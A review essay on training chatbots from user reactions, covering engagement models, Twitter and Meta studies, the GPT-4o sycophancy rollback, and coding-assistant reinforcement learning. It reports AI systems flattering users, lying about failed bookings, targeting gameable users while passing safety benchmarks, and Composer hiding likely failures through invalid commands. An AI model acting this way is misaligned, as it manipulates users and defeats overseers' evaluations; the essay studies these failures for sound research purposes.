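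Users can also spend longer on less beneficial content for reasons other than impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content with the longest visits is not the most beneficial, it is either more moreish than the most beneficial content, or it holds interest for longer while offering less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

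A user may leave because they have a complete answer. With W = 1, if a single response worth 6 settles the question, the length is 1 and the benefit is 5. If the chatbot instead takes an average of four responses worth 2 each, the length is 4 and the benefit is 4. The user has no lapse of self-control in either case, but a label based on length favours the slower chatbot.

In the model, engagement is a reasonable guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Maximising how long users stay then gives them nearly the greatest possible benefit. The equal-value condition is hard for a general chatbot to meet, since one response may fix a broken program and the next may contain only an apology.

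Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies survey users to find out which situation they are in. A company could ask users how long they had wanted to stay. Users of the version that was harder to put down would say five responses on average, while the log would show nine. The difference of four is p / (1 − p), which gives p = 0.8. Alternatively, the company could compare satisfaction across visits of different lengths. If p is greater than q, satisfaction falls with length beyond some point. Either survey would describe whole visits, so a developer would still not know which responses had prolonged them.

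### Returning without wanting to

The proofs depend on premise 4, which the nightly visitor does not fit. In the model, system 2 controls whether a person visits, so nobody makes visits they expect to regret. Returning would then be a more trustworthy signal than staying.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a similar policy. The company cares less about time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

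Some evidence on companionship counts against trusting return visits. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to versions of Llama 3.1 that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, which they created by directly changing the model's internal activity.

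Over the month, participants found the warm versions less engaging, but their sadness at the end of conversations grew. People who had talked to the warm versions also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues call this pattern wanting without liking, and found it in 23% of participants. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones.

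Warmth added about four percentage points to the share of people who showed this pattern, so most of the 23% would have shown it with a cold chatbot too. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants were also required to come back each day, so the study did not measure voluntary return. It does show that people's desire for more conversation can grow while their enjoyment declines, and a log of return visits would reflect only the desire.

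### Estimating value from one trusted action

If engagement and value differ, a developer could treat value as a hidden variable and estimate it from several actions. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this for Twitter's notifications about tweets. They point out that people reply to tweets because they are angry, and "like" tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

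Their method needs one action whose meaning is clear, which they call an anchor. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. Let V be 1 if the user values the tweet, A be 1 if they press the button, and b stand for their other actions. It follows that

P(V = 0 | b) = P(A = 1 | b) / P(A = 1 | V = 0, b).

This resembles Elkan and Noto's correction for missing positives, but uses known negatives instead of known positives. The denominator is the probability that a user presses the button on an unwanted tweet. To estimate it, the 2020 study compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with notifications its algorithm chose. The study assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones.

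The propensity depended on whether users had opened the tweet, and ignoring this badly distorted the results. Suppose, for illustration, that users press the button on 0.7% of the tweets they click. If the propensity is 1%, then 70% of clicked tweets were unwanted. But people often click a tweet to find out whether they want it and only then press the button, so the propensity is higher after a click. If it is 2%, only 35% were unwanted. In the real data, allowing for this higher propensity raised the estimated chance that a user valued a clicked tweet from 0.32 to 0.65. A simpler model, which assumed that all actions were independent given whether the user valued the tweet, estimated this chance as zero.

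The final model estimated a 0.93 probability that a user valued a tweet they replied to. This seems high, given that the study opens with the example of angry replies. Someone who replies in anger may want to carry on the argument, and so may be less likely to press "See less often" than someone who is bored. The model would then wrongly count the unpressed button as evidence of approval.

Milli and colleagues assume that notifications are random, but they acknowledge that if Twitter's algorithm had learned to choose tweets that get clicks, part of the difference between the two sets would reflect clickability instead of value. They checked whether the estimates were in a sensible order but did not compare them with users' own opinions.

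### Asking Twitter users

Five years later, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did ask users what they wanted to see, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people and collected two sets of tweets for each. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the person, ranked by predicted engagement. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

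Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological order. So on political tweets, users' actions conflicted with their stated preferences. The small positive result overall suggests that engagement can still carry some information about what people want.

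The 2025 study also tried ranking the same tweets by participants' answers. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. It is unclear whether this would be better for users, so the study separates users' judgements from what benefits them, as well as from their actions.

More recent evidence suggests that replies are a particularly poor guide to users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked American users of X, formerly Twitter, about their personal values and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. For likes and reposts, the average correlation was between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on the action and the user's party. For replies, it was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07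 among Democrats. This fits the case of the insulted user, but the sample was small, with only about 65 replies among 961 recorded actions (6.8%). The finding matters because X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

### The case for revealed preference

None of this shows that people's stated judgements are a better target than their actions. Users act unprompted, on questions they chose and with something at stake. A programmer who copies an answer into her project will face the consequences if it is wrong. Pang and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, spent an average of 25 seconds on each comparison, and the responses were to somebody else. Economists have often preferred choices to survey answers for similar reasons. Survey answers may not predict what people do, and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

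Han and colleagues at Meta make a related argument against paid annotators. Logs at least come from the chatbot's users, while annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote. If those guidelines reward thorough answers and most users want quick ones, even careful annotators will reproduce the researchers' mistake.

To choose their signal, they looked at which reactions on a user's first day predicted that the user would be active 8 to 14 days later. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These estimates control for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. The reward model also generalised well to versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts. Across ten such versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95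 with changes in the rate of heart reactions.

This is good evidence that hearts are meaningful and predictable, but it compares one user action with another. Cheerful people might both send more hearts and stay longer. Han and colleagues also note that users often send a heart to close a conversation warmly, and such a heart may be more a way of saying goodbye than a judgement of quality. They call hearts a practical proxy and do not claim to measure true satisfaction.

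A defender of revealed preference can also reject Kleinberg and colleagues' first premise. Someone who chats with a fictional pirate every evening but says he would rather read poetry may be describing the person he would like to seem. It is not obvious that his stated preference should overrule his behaviour. A developer who always sides with the reflective answer risks imposing a solemn idea of a good life on users, and a developer who decides what benefits them risks imposing even more.

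The argument is strongest for entertainment. Someone who opens an app to pass an hour with a story wants to stay for the hour, so engagement may itself be the target. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for content whose value rises with its moreishness. Setting v = 2 + 0.8p in the earlier example makes responses that are harder to put down more enjoyable too.

| p | Value per response | Expected length | Expected benefit |
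|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.64 | 9 | 4.2 |

Users benefit more from longer visits up to an average of six responses, after which they stay longer but benefit less. Even a developer who only wants to entertain therefore needs a way to tell whether the chatbot has passed that point. The choice of which user action to train on also matters, since on Chai's app the label that lengthened conversations most was not the best for retention.

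Asking users can help if the developer asks at the right time. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the two at any point in the month. Asking straight after the response is probably enough for a spreadsheet formula, but a developer who asks about a companion only after the first evening will overestimate how much people like the warm version a month later.

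## Training a language model to obtain the action

The seventh assumption is that training does not affect the source of the labels. This was safe to assume in relation extraction, because training an extractor could not alter Freebase or an old newspaper article. But a chatbot's labels come from users, who read what the newly trained policy writes and react to it.

### Two ways to get a higher score

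Training can raise a policy's score in two ways. The policy may learn to give responses that the reward model overrates, in which case users do not perform the predicted actions. Or it may change its users so that they perform the action more often. In the invented example below, a chatbot that used to give plain answers learns to open with praise.

| Share of responses with a heart | Plain answers | Answers with praise |
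|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the old log | 10% | 20% |
| In the first week | 10% | 13% |
| After three months | 9% | 18% |

In the first week, answers with praise get far fewer hearts than the reward model predicted, and retraining on that week's log would lower their score to 13%. Over the next three months, users come to expect praise, and retraining on the later log would raise the score to 18%. Retraining on fresh logs therefore corrects the original overrating at first, but later rewards the chatbot for having changed its users.

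The later log looks the same as it would if the answers had improved. To tell whether the users had changed instead, a developer could keep a random group of them on the old chatbot and later show both groups the same responses. In the example, the control group would put hearts on 13% of the answers with praise, and the other users on 18%. Someone would still have to decide whether the change was harmful, since users can also learn to recognise good answers.

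*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys research on predictions that influence what they predict. It distinguishes learning, where a model fits the data as they are, from steering, where the model shifts the data towards a distribution it fits better. A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data that appear once it is in use. A better model may still exist, but the new data give no reason to look for it, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers.

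Some responses lead users to take the logged action without being good and without changing the users, as when an insult provokes a reply. Collecting new logs does not correct this, because users really do take the action. When label errors depend on content (instance-dependent noise), training moves the policy towards the content whose reward the errors inflate most. A reward model that slightly overvalues cheerfulness may do little harm when it scores ordinary responses, but much more once a policy has learned to write the most cheerful response possible.

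Fresh logs also do little to correct scores that are too low. If the reward model underrates short answers, the policy stops writing them, so no new labels show the mistake. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study this problem for decisions such as lending, where the outcome is known only for accepted applicants. They show that retraining on the observed labels alone can push the model in the wrong direction and undermine the usual guarantee that retraining reaches a stable model.

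### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to obtain hearts, which they had chosen partly for their link to retention, and tested the trained chatbot on live users. Their reward model had accurately predicted how often earlier chatbots received hearts, but this could not show what would happen once a chatbot was trained to obtain them.

Only 0.1% of messages had a heart, so a random sample of a million would contain about 1,000 positive examples. Han and colleagues instead built a set of a million examples in which 10% had a heart. In an ideal classifier, this multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111 for every response, which inflates the predicted rates but leaves the ranking unchanged. The reward model was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that took as input the response and up to ten preceding turns of conversation. It scored a message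 with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time.

Han and colleagues expected the reward model to improve only tone and style, because it was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier barely reduced the reward model's bias against valid refusals, so they relied on a separate safety reward.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every version, and only the weight on hearts differed. For each prompt, the model generated four responses, and training favoured the one with the highest score. Training also penalised the model for drifting far from its starting point. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

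| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average score for hearts | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model's average score for hearts rose by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one. Users did give more hearts, and although the increases were smaller than predicted, their 95% confidence intervals (roughly 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%) include the predictions. There is thus little sign that the policy merely exploited errors in the reward model.

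The behavior that users gave hearts for is less reassuring. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the chatbot said goodbye each time.

The farewells probably earned some extra hearts, but fewer than the reward model predicted. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often give hearts when ending a conversation. A goodbye in reply to a greeting has no such advantage, and retraining on fresh logs would probably lower its score. Even if every added "bye" had earned hearts at twice the average rate, this would explain only about 2 points of the 28% increase. Most of the rest presumably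 came from the warmer tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Only differences between these helpfulness scores are meaningful, so the losses of 4% and 16% that Han and colleagues report are not meaningful as percentages. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the differences of 0.07 and 0.25 points imply that an annotator would prefer the baseline's response about 52% and 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by just over a point in both versions, and tripling the weight on hearts did not raise them further.

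The live results cover hearts but not retention, which was the reason for choosing hearts. Han and colleagues caution that retention is much harder to predict from individual responses. A chatbot that keeps saying goodbye might receive hearts while cutting short conversations that users wanted to continue.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

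The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its other changes included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that in combination they "may have played a part" in the model's sycophancy. The company believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

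OpenAI changed several things at once, so this is weaker evidence about user ratings than Meta's study, where the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes a similar difficulty in research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, where some forms of sycophancy can grow during training but it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their interaction is responsible.

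Before release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and people seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly chosen users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because of the favourable results. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

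OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later reporting makes that remedy look less certain. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) cite four employees who said that test users preferred the update and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return visits, which OpenAI treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, therefore favored the update, as the ratings did.

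The investigation also reports that teams at OpenAI identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. This may be consistent with the company's account, in which the ratings were one contributor, but it attributes more of the problem to them.

The episode does not show whether the update changed its users, since it was fully available for only a few days. *Who's in Charge?*, the analysis of Claude conversations, has some evidence on this. It classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions had more positive ratings than average.

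In a smaller group of conversations, *Who's in Charge?* found signs that the distortion had actually happened. Ratings were again above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had sent a message the chatbot wrote for them or otherwise acted against their values, and many of these latter users expressed regret. A rating can reflect harm that the user has noticed, but a user who now believes something false has no complaint to make, and retraining on that user's thumbs-up would encourage more responses like the ones that misled them.

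These data are observational, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The same researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite distortion. This did not substantially change the share of distorting responses, although one would have expected a rise from the ratings alone.

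### Simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the risk before the GPT-4o update by training Llama 3 8B on feedback from simulated users, most of them played by the same model. The training used KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and so suits thumbs-up data. After each round, the updated model held new conversations, which supplied the labels for the next round.

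They built four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 starting points in all.

| Conversation | What earned good feedback | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | To lie about it, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user takes the action and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
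| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all of these cases. Fresh labels did not prevent it, because the simulated users did reward it. The chatbot clearly changed the user only in the conversations about risky actions, where it made the user more likely to do something that would lead to better ratings later. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

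They then made most of the therapy users resistant and called the remaining minority, who would reward encouragement, gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, even descriptions that did not call them gullible, and encouraged only them. If such a chatbot harmed every gameable user, 98% of its conversations would still be normal. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

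The simulations show what this kind of training can produce if some users give such feedback, but not how many real users do. Among later evidence, the GPT-4o episode is consistent with real users rewarding flattery, and the Claude ratings show that some people approve of conversations that mislead them. Neither shows that a deployed chatbot learned from feedback to single out susceptible users.

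Later simulations have given more mixed results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over a simulated audience of 20 characters, played by GPT-4o-mini. In the most striking case, a Qwen model's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with those of the untrained version, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which El and Zou report as a 188.6% increase.

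On the same task, training also made a Llama model's posts more popular, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Of ten combinations of model and harmful behaviour, this was the only one in which the harm decreased. The audience stayed the same throughout, so these results are about finding persuasive text, not changing people. El and Zou also asked people to compare product descriptions, and the participants chose the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Success with a simulated audience can therefore carry over to real people, at least for sales pitches.

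### Code that programmers keep

Companies that make programming tools have reported some of the clearest successes. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it on whether programmers accept the suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

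0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This gives silence from the model a definite value, which a reward for acceptances alone would not.

The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The model had mainly learned to leave out suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

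Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company released a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it against a set of tests. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which may itself have pleased users.

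Composer learned to exploit its training in two ways. It reads files and runs programs by issuing commands, and Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

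Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback, because they are trying to get something done. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That condition is hard to meet. Cursor caught the excess questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, a measure separate from the reward.

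GitHub's Copilot shows why the choice of action matters. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions, according to its *The road to better completions*. The company then began to count the characters that programmers accepted and kept. A newer model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. GitHub trained this model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for the quality, relevance and helpfulness of its code. Although these rewards were not user signals, an early version still exploited them by adding too many comments.

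Programming suits this kind of training because users often discover mistakes in code soon. Code that is still in place an hour later has usually worked when someone used it, although it may also remain because nobody has looked at it. If a model praises a weak business plan, nothing in the conversation tests that praise in a comparable way.

### Mixed rewards and limits on drift

Developers commonly combine the user signal with other rewards. This helped at Meta, where the moderate version received more heart reactions with a small loss of helpfulness and few obvious tricks. But OpenAI believed that adding rewards had weakened the influence of the reward that restrained sycophancy, so changing any part of the mixture can shift the balance.

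At Meta, each reward also had its own set of prompts. By Han and colleagues' description, a needless goodbye in response to a prompt from the hearts set would have earned its full score for hearts, with no direct penalty from the helpfulness reward. They suggest that future training reward a response for hearts only if it is helpful enough. A goodbye would then earn that reward if the user is leaving, but not if the user has just arrived.

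Such a condition is only as reliable as the model that checks it. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, and this often reduced harmful behaviour. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which the checking model was less likely to detect. Adding general safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks, which could make a harmful chatbot look safe.

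A penalty on drift limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. If π₀ is the original policy, r the reward and λ the strength of the penalty, the policy with the best balance between the two satisfies

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ ).

Suppose the original chatbot flatters a user 1% of the time, and flattery scores one point higher than any alternative. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, the best policy flatters about 7% of the time. Halving λ to 0.25 raises this to about 36%. A better answer that started at 1% and had the same one-point lead would become more common by the same amount, so the penalty limits the benefit of a good reward as well as the damage from a bad one. Meta's policy had a penalty of this kind and still learned to say goodbye too often.

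Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 against a reward model built from old conversations, which improved its average benchmark score. This avoided the risk of the new policy influencing users' labels, because the users in those conversations never saw it. The policy could still exploit errors in the reward model, and no users were there to react if it did.

### Longer-term signals and fresh logs

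Waiting longer helps if something tests the response in the meantime. A programmer who keeps a suggestion has usually had a chance to see whether it works, whereas a user who returns to a flattering chatbot the next day may have learned nothing new about its advice. This would explain why retained characters were a better signal than acceptance at GitHub, while OpenAI did not detect the problem with the GPT-4o update from daily return.

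Retraining on fresh logs has a similar limit, which a simple model makes precise. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, supposes that the average outcome for an item x is

s(x) + β(x) h(x),

where h(x) is the current model's prediction. The stable signal s(x) is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and β(x) measures the model's influence. For a chatbot, a response with a higher predicted heart rate appears more often, and β(x) could represent how much users come to favour what they see often. If β(x) is below 1 in size, repeated retraining settles at

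s(x) / (1 − β(x)).

This preserves the order of the responses when β is the same for all of them. Suppose instead that a plain answer has s = 0.30 and β = 0.1, while a flattering one has s = 0.20 and β = 0.6.

| Reward model | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained before it had any influence | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Retrained once | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Retrained twice | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| After many rounds | 0.33 | 0.50 |

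By the second retraining, the flattering answer scores higher. After many rounds, the reward model's predictions are exactly right, because users now put hearts on half of the flattering answers. A developer who checked the predictions against the latest log would find no error.

The sequence of models contains more information than the last model alone. The flattering answer's score rises by 0.12 and then by 0.072, and dividing the second change by the first gives β = 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the first score, 0.20, from the second, 0.32, gives the stable signal, 0.20. Hardt shows that this works before the process has settled, but only if the stable signal and the model's influence stay the same between rounds. If users' tastes also shift because a competitor has released a flattering chatbot, the calculated influence of the developer's own model will include some of that shift.

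Hardt also studies a penalty δ on large predictions, which changes the end point to s(x) / (1 + δ − β(x)). In the example, the plain answer ranks first again with any δ above 0.6. This works because smaller predictions have less influence in the model. But if a chatbot picks the response with the highest score, as Chai's did, shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves its choices unchanged.

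Recovering the stable signal s(x) would remove only the influence of training. s(x) is still the rate at which users heart a response, so if users already hearted flattery before the chatbot learned to flatter them, s(x) includes that preference.

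## Testing a reward model built on logged labels

A reward model can match the labels from the latest log exactly and still score flattery above a plain answer. The usual test, which compares a model's predictions with labels held out from training, does not reveal this if one labelling rule produced all the labels. The test labels then have the same systematic errors as the training labels, so the test counts a model's predictions as correct when they repeat those errors.

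The invented refusal example shows how misleading such a test can be. In that example, 19% of the refusals and 34% of the compliant answers received positive labels, although 90% of the refusals and only 30% of the compliant answers were good. Suppose a developer compares two reward models. One always scores compliant answers higher, as a model trained on this log would, and the other always scores refusals higher. Each test pair contains a refusal and a compliant answer, one labeled positive and the other negative.

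| | Accuracy on logged labels | Accuracy on judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Scores compliant answers higher | 69% | 5% |
| Scores refusals higher | 31% | 95% |

The developer would choose the wrong model, and a larger test set from the same log would only make the choice look safer.

### Extractors checked by hand

Researchers in relation extraction relied on tests of this kind for years. *Manual Evaluation Matters* (Gao et al., 2021) introduced a hand-labelled alternative for the newspaper collection of Riedel and colleagues. Annotators read every test sentence that had a positive label, along with the unlabelled sentences that BERT, a pre-trained language model, scored as most likely to express a relation. They did not see the database labels.

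Only 69.1% of the facts in the database's labels were correct, and those labels covered 33.9% of the facts the annotators found. The labels were wrong for 53% of the entity pairs. Hogan cites this figure, but it does not describe the whole collection, because the database marked 96% of the test sentences as having no relation and the annotators read only the most suspicious of these. *Active Testing* (2020) took a random sample of 400 entity pairs from the test set and found 35 (8.75%) wrongly marked as unrelated, close to the 8.5% that Min and colleagues had found.

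Gao and colleagues then tested existing extractors against both kinds of label. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Extractor | Database labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 20.0 | 48.7 |
| Network with weighted sentences | 32.2 | 56.8 |
| RL-DSRE | 32.6 | 55.1 |
| BGWA | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| RESIDE | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| BERT | 50.5 | 61.3 |

The columns cover different sets of sentences, so only the order within each column is informative. Apart from BERT, RESIDE was the best system on the database's labels, but it was the worst on the human labels, behind even the plain network. RESIDE and BGWA also use the types of the entities, such as person or city, and Gao and colleagues suspect that they learned to guess relations from these types. Such guesses do well on the database's labels because the labelling rule also ignores what the sentence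 says.

BERT came first in both columns, but its most confident predictions were less reliable than they had seemed. On the same test items, its top predictions were better than those of the sentence-weighting network when judged by the database's labels, but worse when judged by people's labels. Most of BERT's errors were true facts that the text did not state. For example, BERT read a sentence saying that Arthur Schnitzler wrote a story set in Vienna and inferred that he was born there. He was, so a test based on the database counts the answer as correct. Hiding the entities' names from BERT made its top predictions more precise.

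The overall scores also hid how the extractors' differences varied by relation. Four relations made up 80% of the test items, and the extractors performed about equally well on those. The extractors differed mainly on the rarer relations, which had little influence on the average.

### Predictable hearts

The 0.95 correlation that Han and colleagues found shows that hearts are predictable, but it doesn't show that high-scoring responses are good. Their review of the training data found that hearts typically went to cheerful messages, farewells, and factual answers that users perceived as correct. A user who believes a false answer may also give it a heart, and a test on held-out hearts would then count a high score for that answer as a success. One high-scoring response told the user to "keep shining your light" and offered a listening ear, a reply that would suit almost any conversation.

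A live test has the same limitation if it measures the action that supplied the labels. Chai's tests, for example, measured conversation length, which also supplied its length label. Peng and colleagues tested WildReward more independently, on benchmarks whose labels did not come from the follow-up messages it was trained on.

### A few clean labels

An independent test requires clean labels, which usually means paying people to judge responses. A developer who has such labels could also train on them. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) examined how much weak supervision adds in that case, testing five methods on eight datasets, including two for relation extraction. Researchers had been using clean validation data, often thousands of examples, to choose settings for these methods and decide when to stop training, even though the methods appear to need only weak labels.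 An ordinary classifier trained on the validation data alone outperformed all five methods in almost every case.

They then replaced the clean validation labels with labels from the same weak sources as the training data. The five methods barely outperformed the weak labels themselves, and settings chosen with these labels were no better than random ones. A developer who uses held-out hearts to choose a reward model's settings risks the same result.

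For most of the text and relation datasets, training on 10 to 20 clean examples per class was enough to match COSINE, one of the strongest weakly supervised methods. With fewer than five per class, COSINE was better. Two tasks of finding names in text needed 50 and 400 clean sentences to match it. Training first on the weak labels and then on the clean ones did as well as the more elaborate methods. But with 50 clean examples per class, or 500 sentences for the name-finding tasks, adding weak labels improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

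Clean labels were most useful when they contradicted the weak ones. Results were best when about half of the clean labels agreed with the weak labels, and much worse when more than 70% did. If most of a log's labels are right, clean labels for a random sample will mostly agree with them, so it may help to search deliberately for errors.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied in *Stronger Than You Think*. They reproduced these results on the older datasets but argued that those datasets were too easy, because most had only a few classes of similar size and required no specialised knowledge. Weak labels helped more on harder tasks. When sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types or product reviews into 31 categories, a classifier trained only on clean labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match one that also used weak labels. Another task was to find unfair clauses in terms of service,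 where over 90% of the sentences belonged to one class. With all 200 available clean labels, the F1 score was 0.58 if the classifier had first trained on weak labels and 0.35 if it had not.

The quality of the rules mattered too. For a chemistry dataset, Zhang and colleagues rewrote some of the rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, which raised their precision from 0.55 to 0.63. The number of clean labels needed to match the result rose from about 800 to 1,600. An earlier industrial case study, *Snorkel DryBell* (2018), put the number at about 12,000 hand labels for one task and 80,000 for another.

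Zhang and colleagues also used clean labels in their weakly supervised training, both to decide when to stop and for a final round of training. The disagreement is therefore about how many clean labels the weak ones can replace, and both sides accept that a developer needs some.

A few dozen judgements are unlikely to cover the many kinds of request that a general chatbot answers, so its reward model probably does not belong with the easy datasets, even if it only has to separate good responses from bad ones. A large log could be valuable for its breadth if its labels measure the right thing. People wrote the rules in these experiments to identify the intended classes, but users do not press a heart button to label data.

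### The dispute over follow-up messages

Follow-up messages should be closer to judgements than heart reactions are, because users often explain what was wrong. Researchers disagree about how much these messages improve a model, and much of the disagreement is about how to test for improvement.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, first tested whether a prompted model can find feedback. On an existing test set of selected messages that all contained feedback, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 100% and a recall of 69%. The researchers then labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, another public collection. On this more realistic test, precision fell to 61% and recall to 36%. The older set had made the detector look better than it was, because a detector can hardly produce false positives when every message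 contains feedback.

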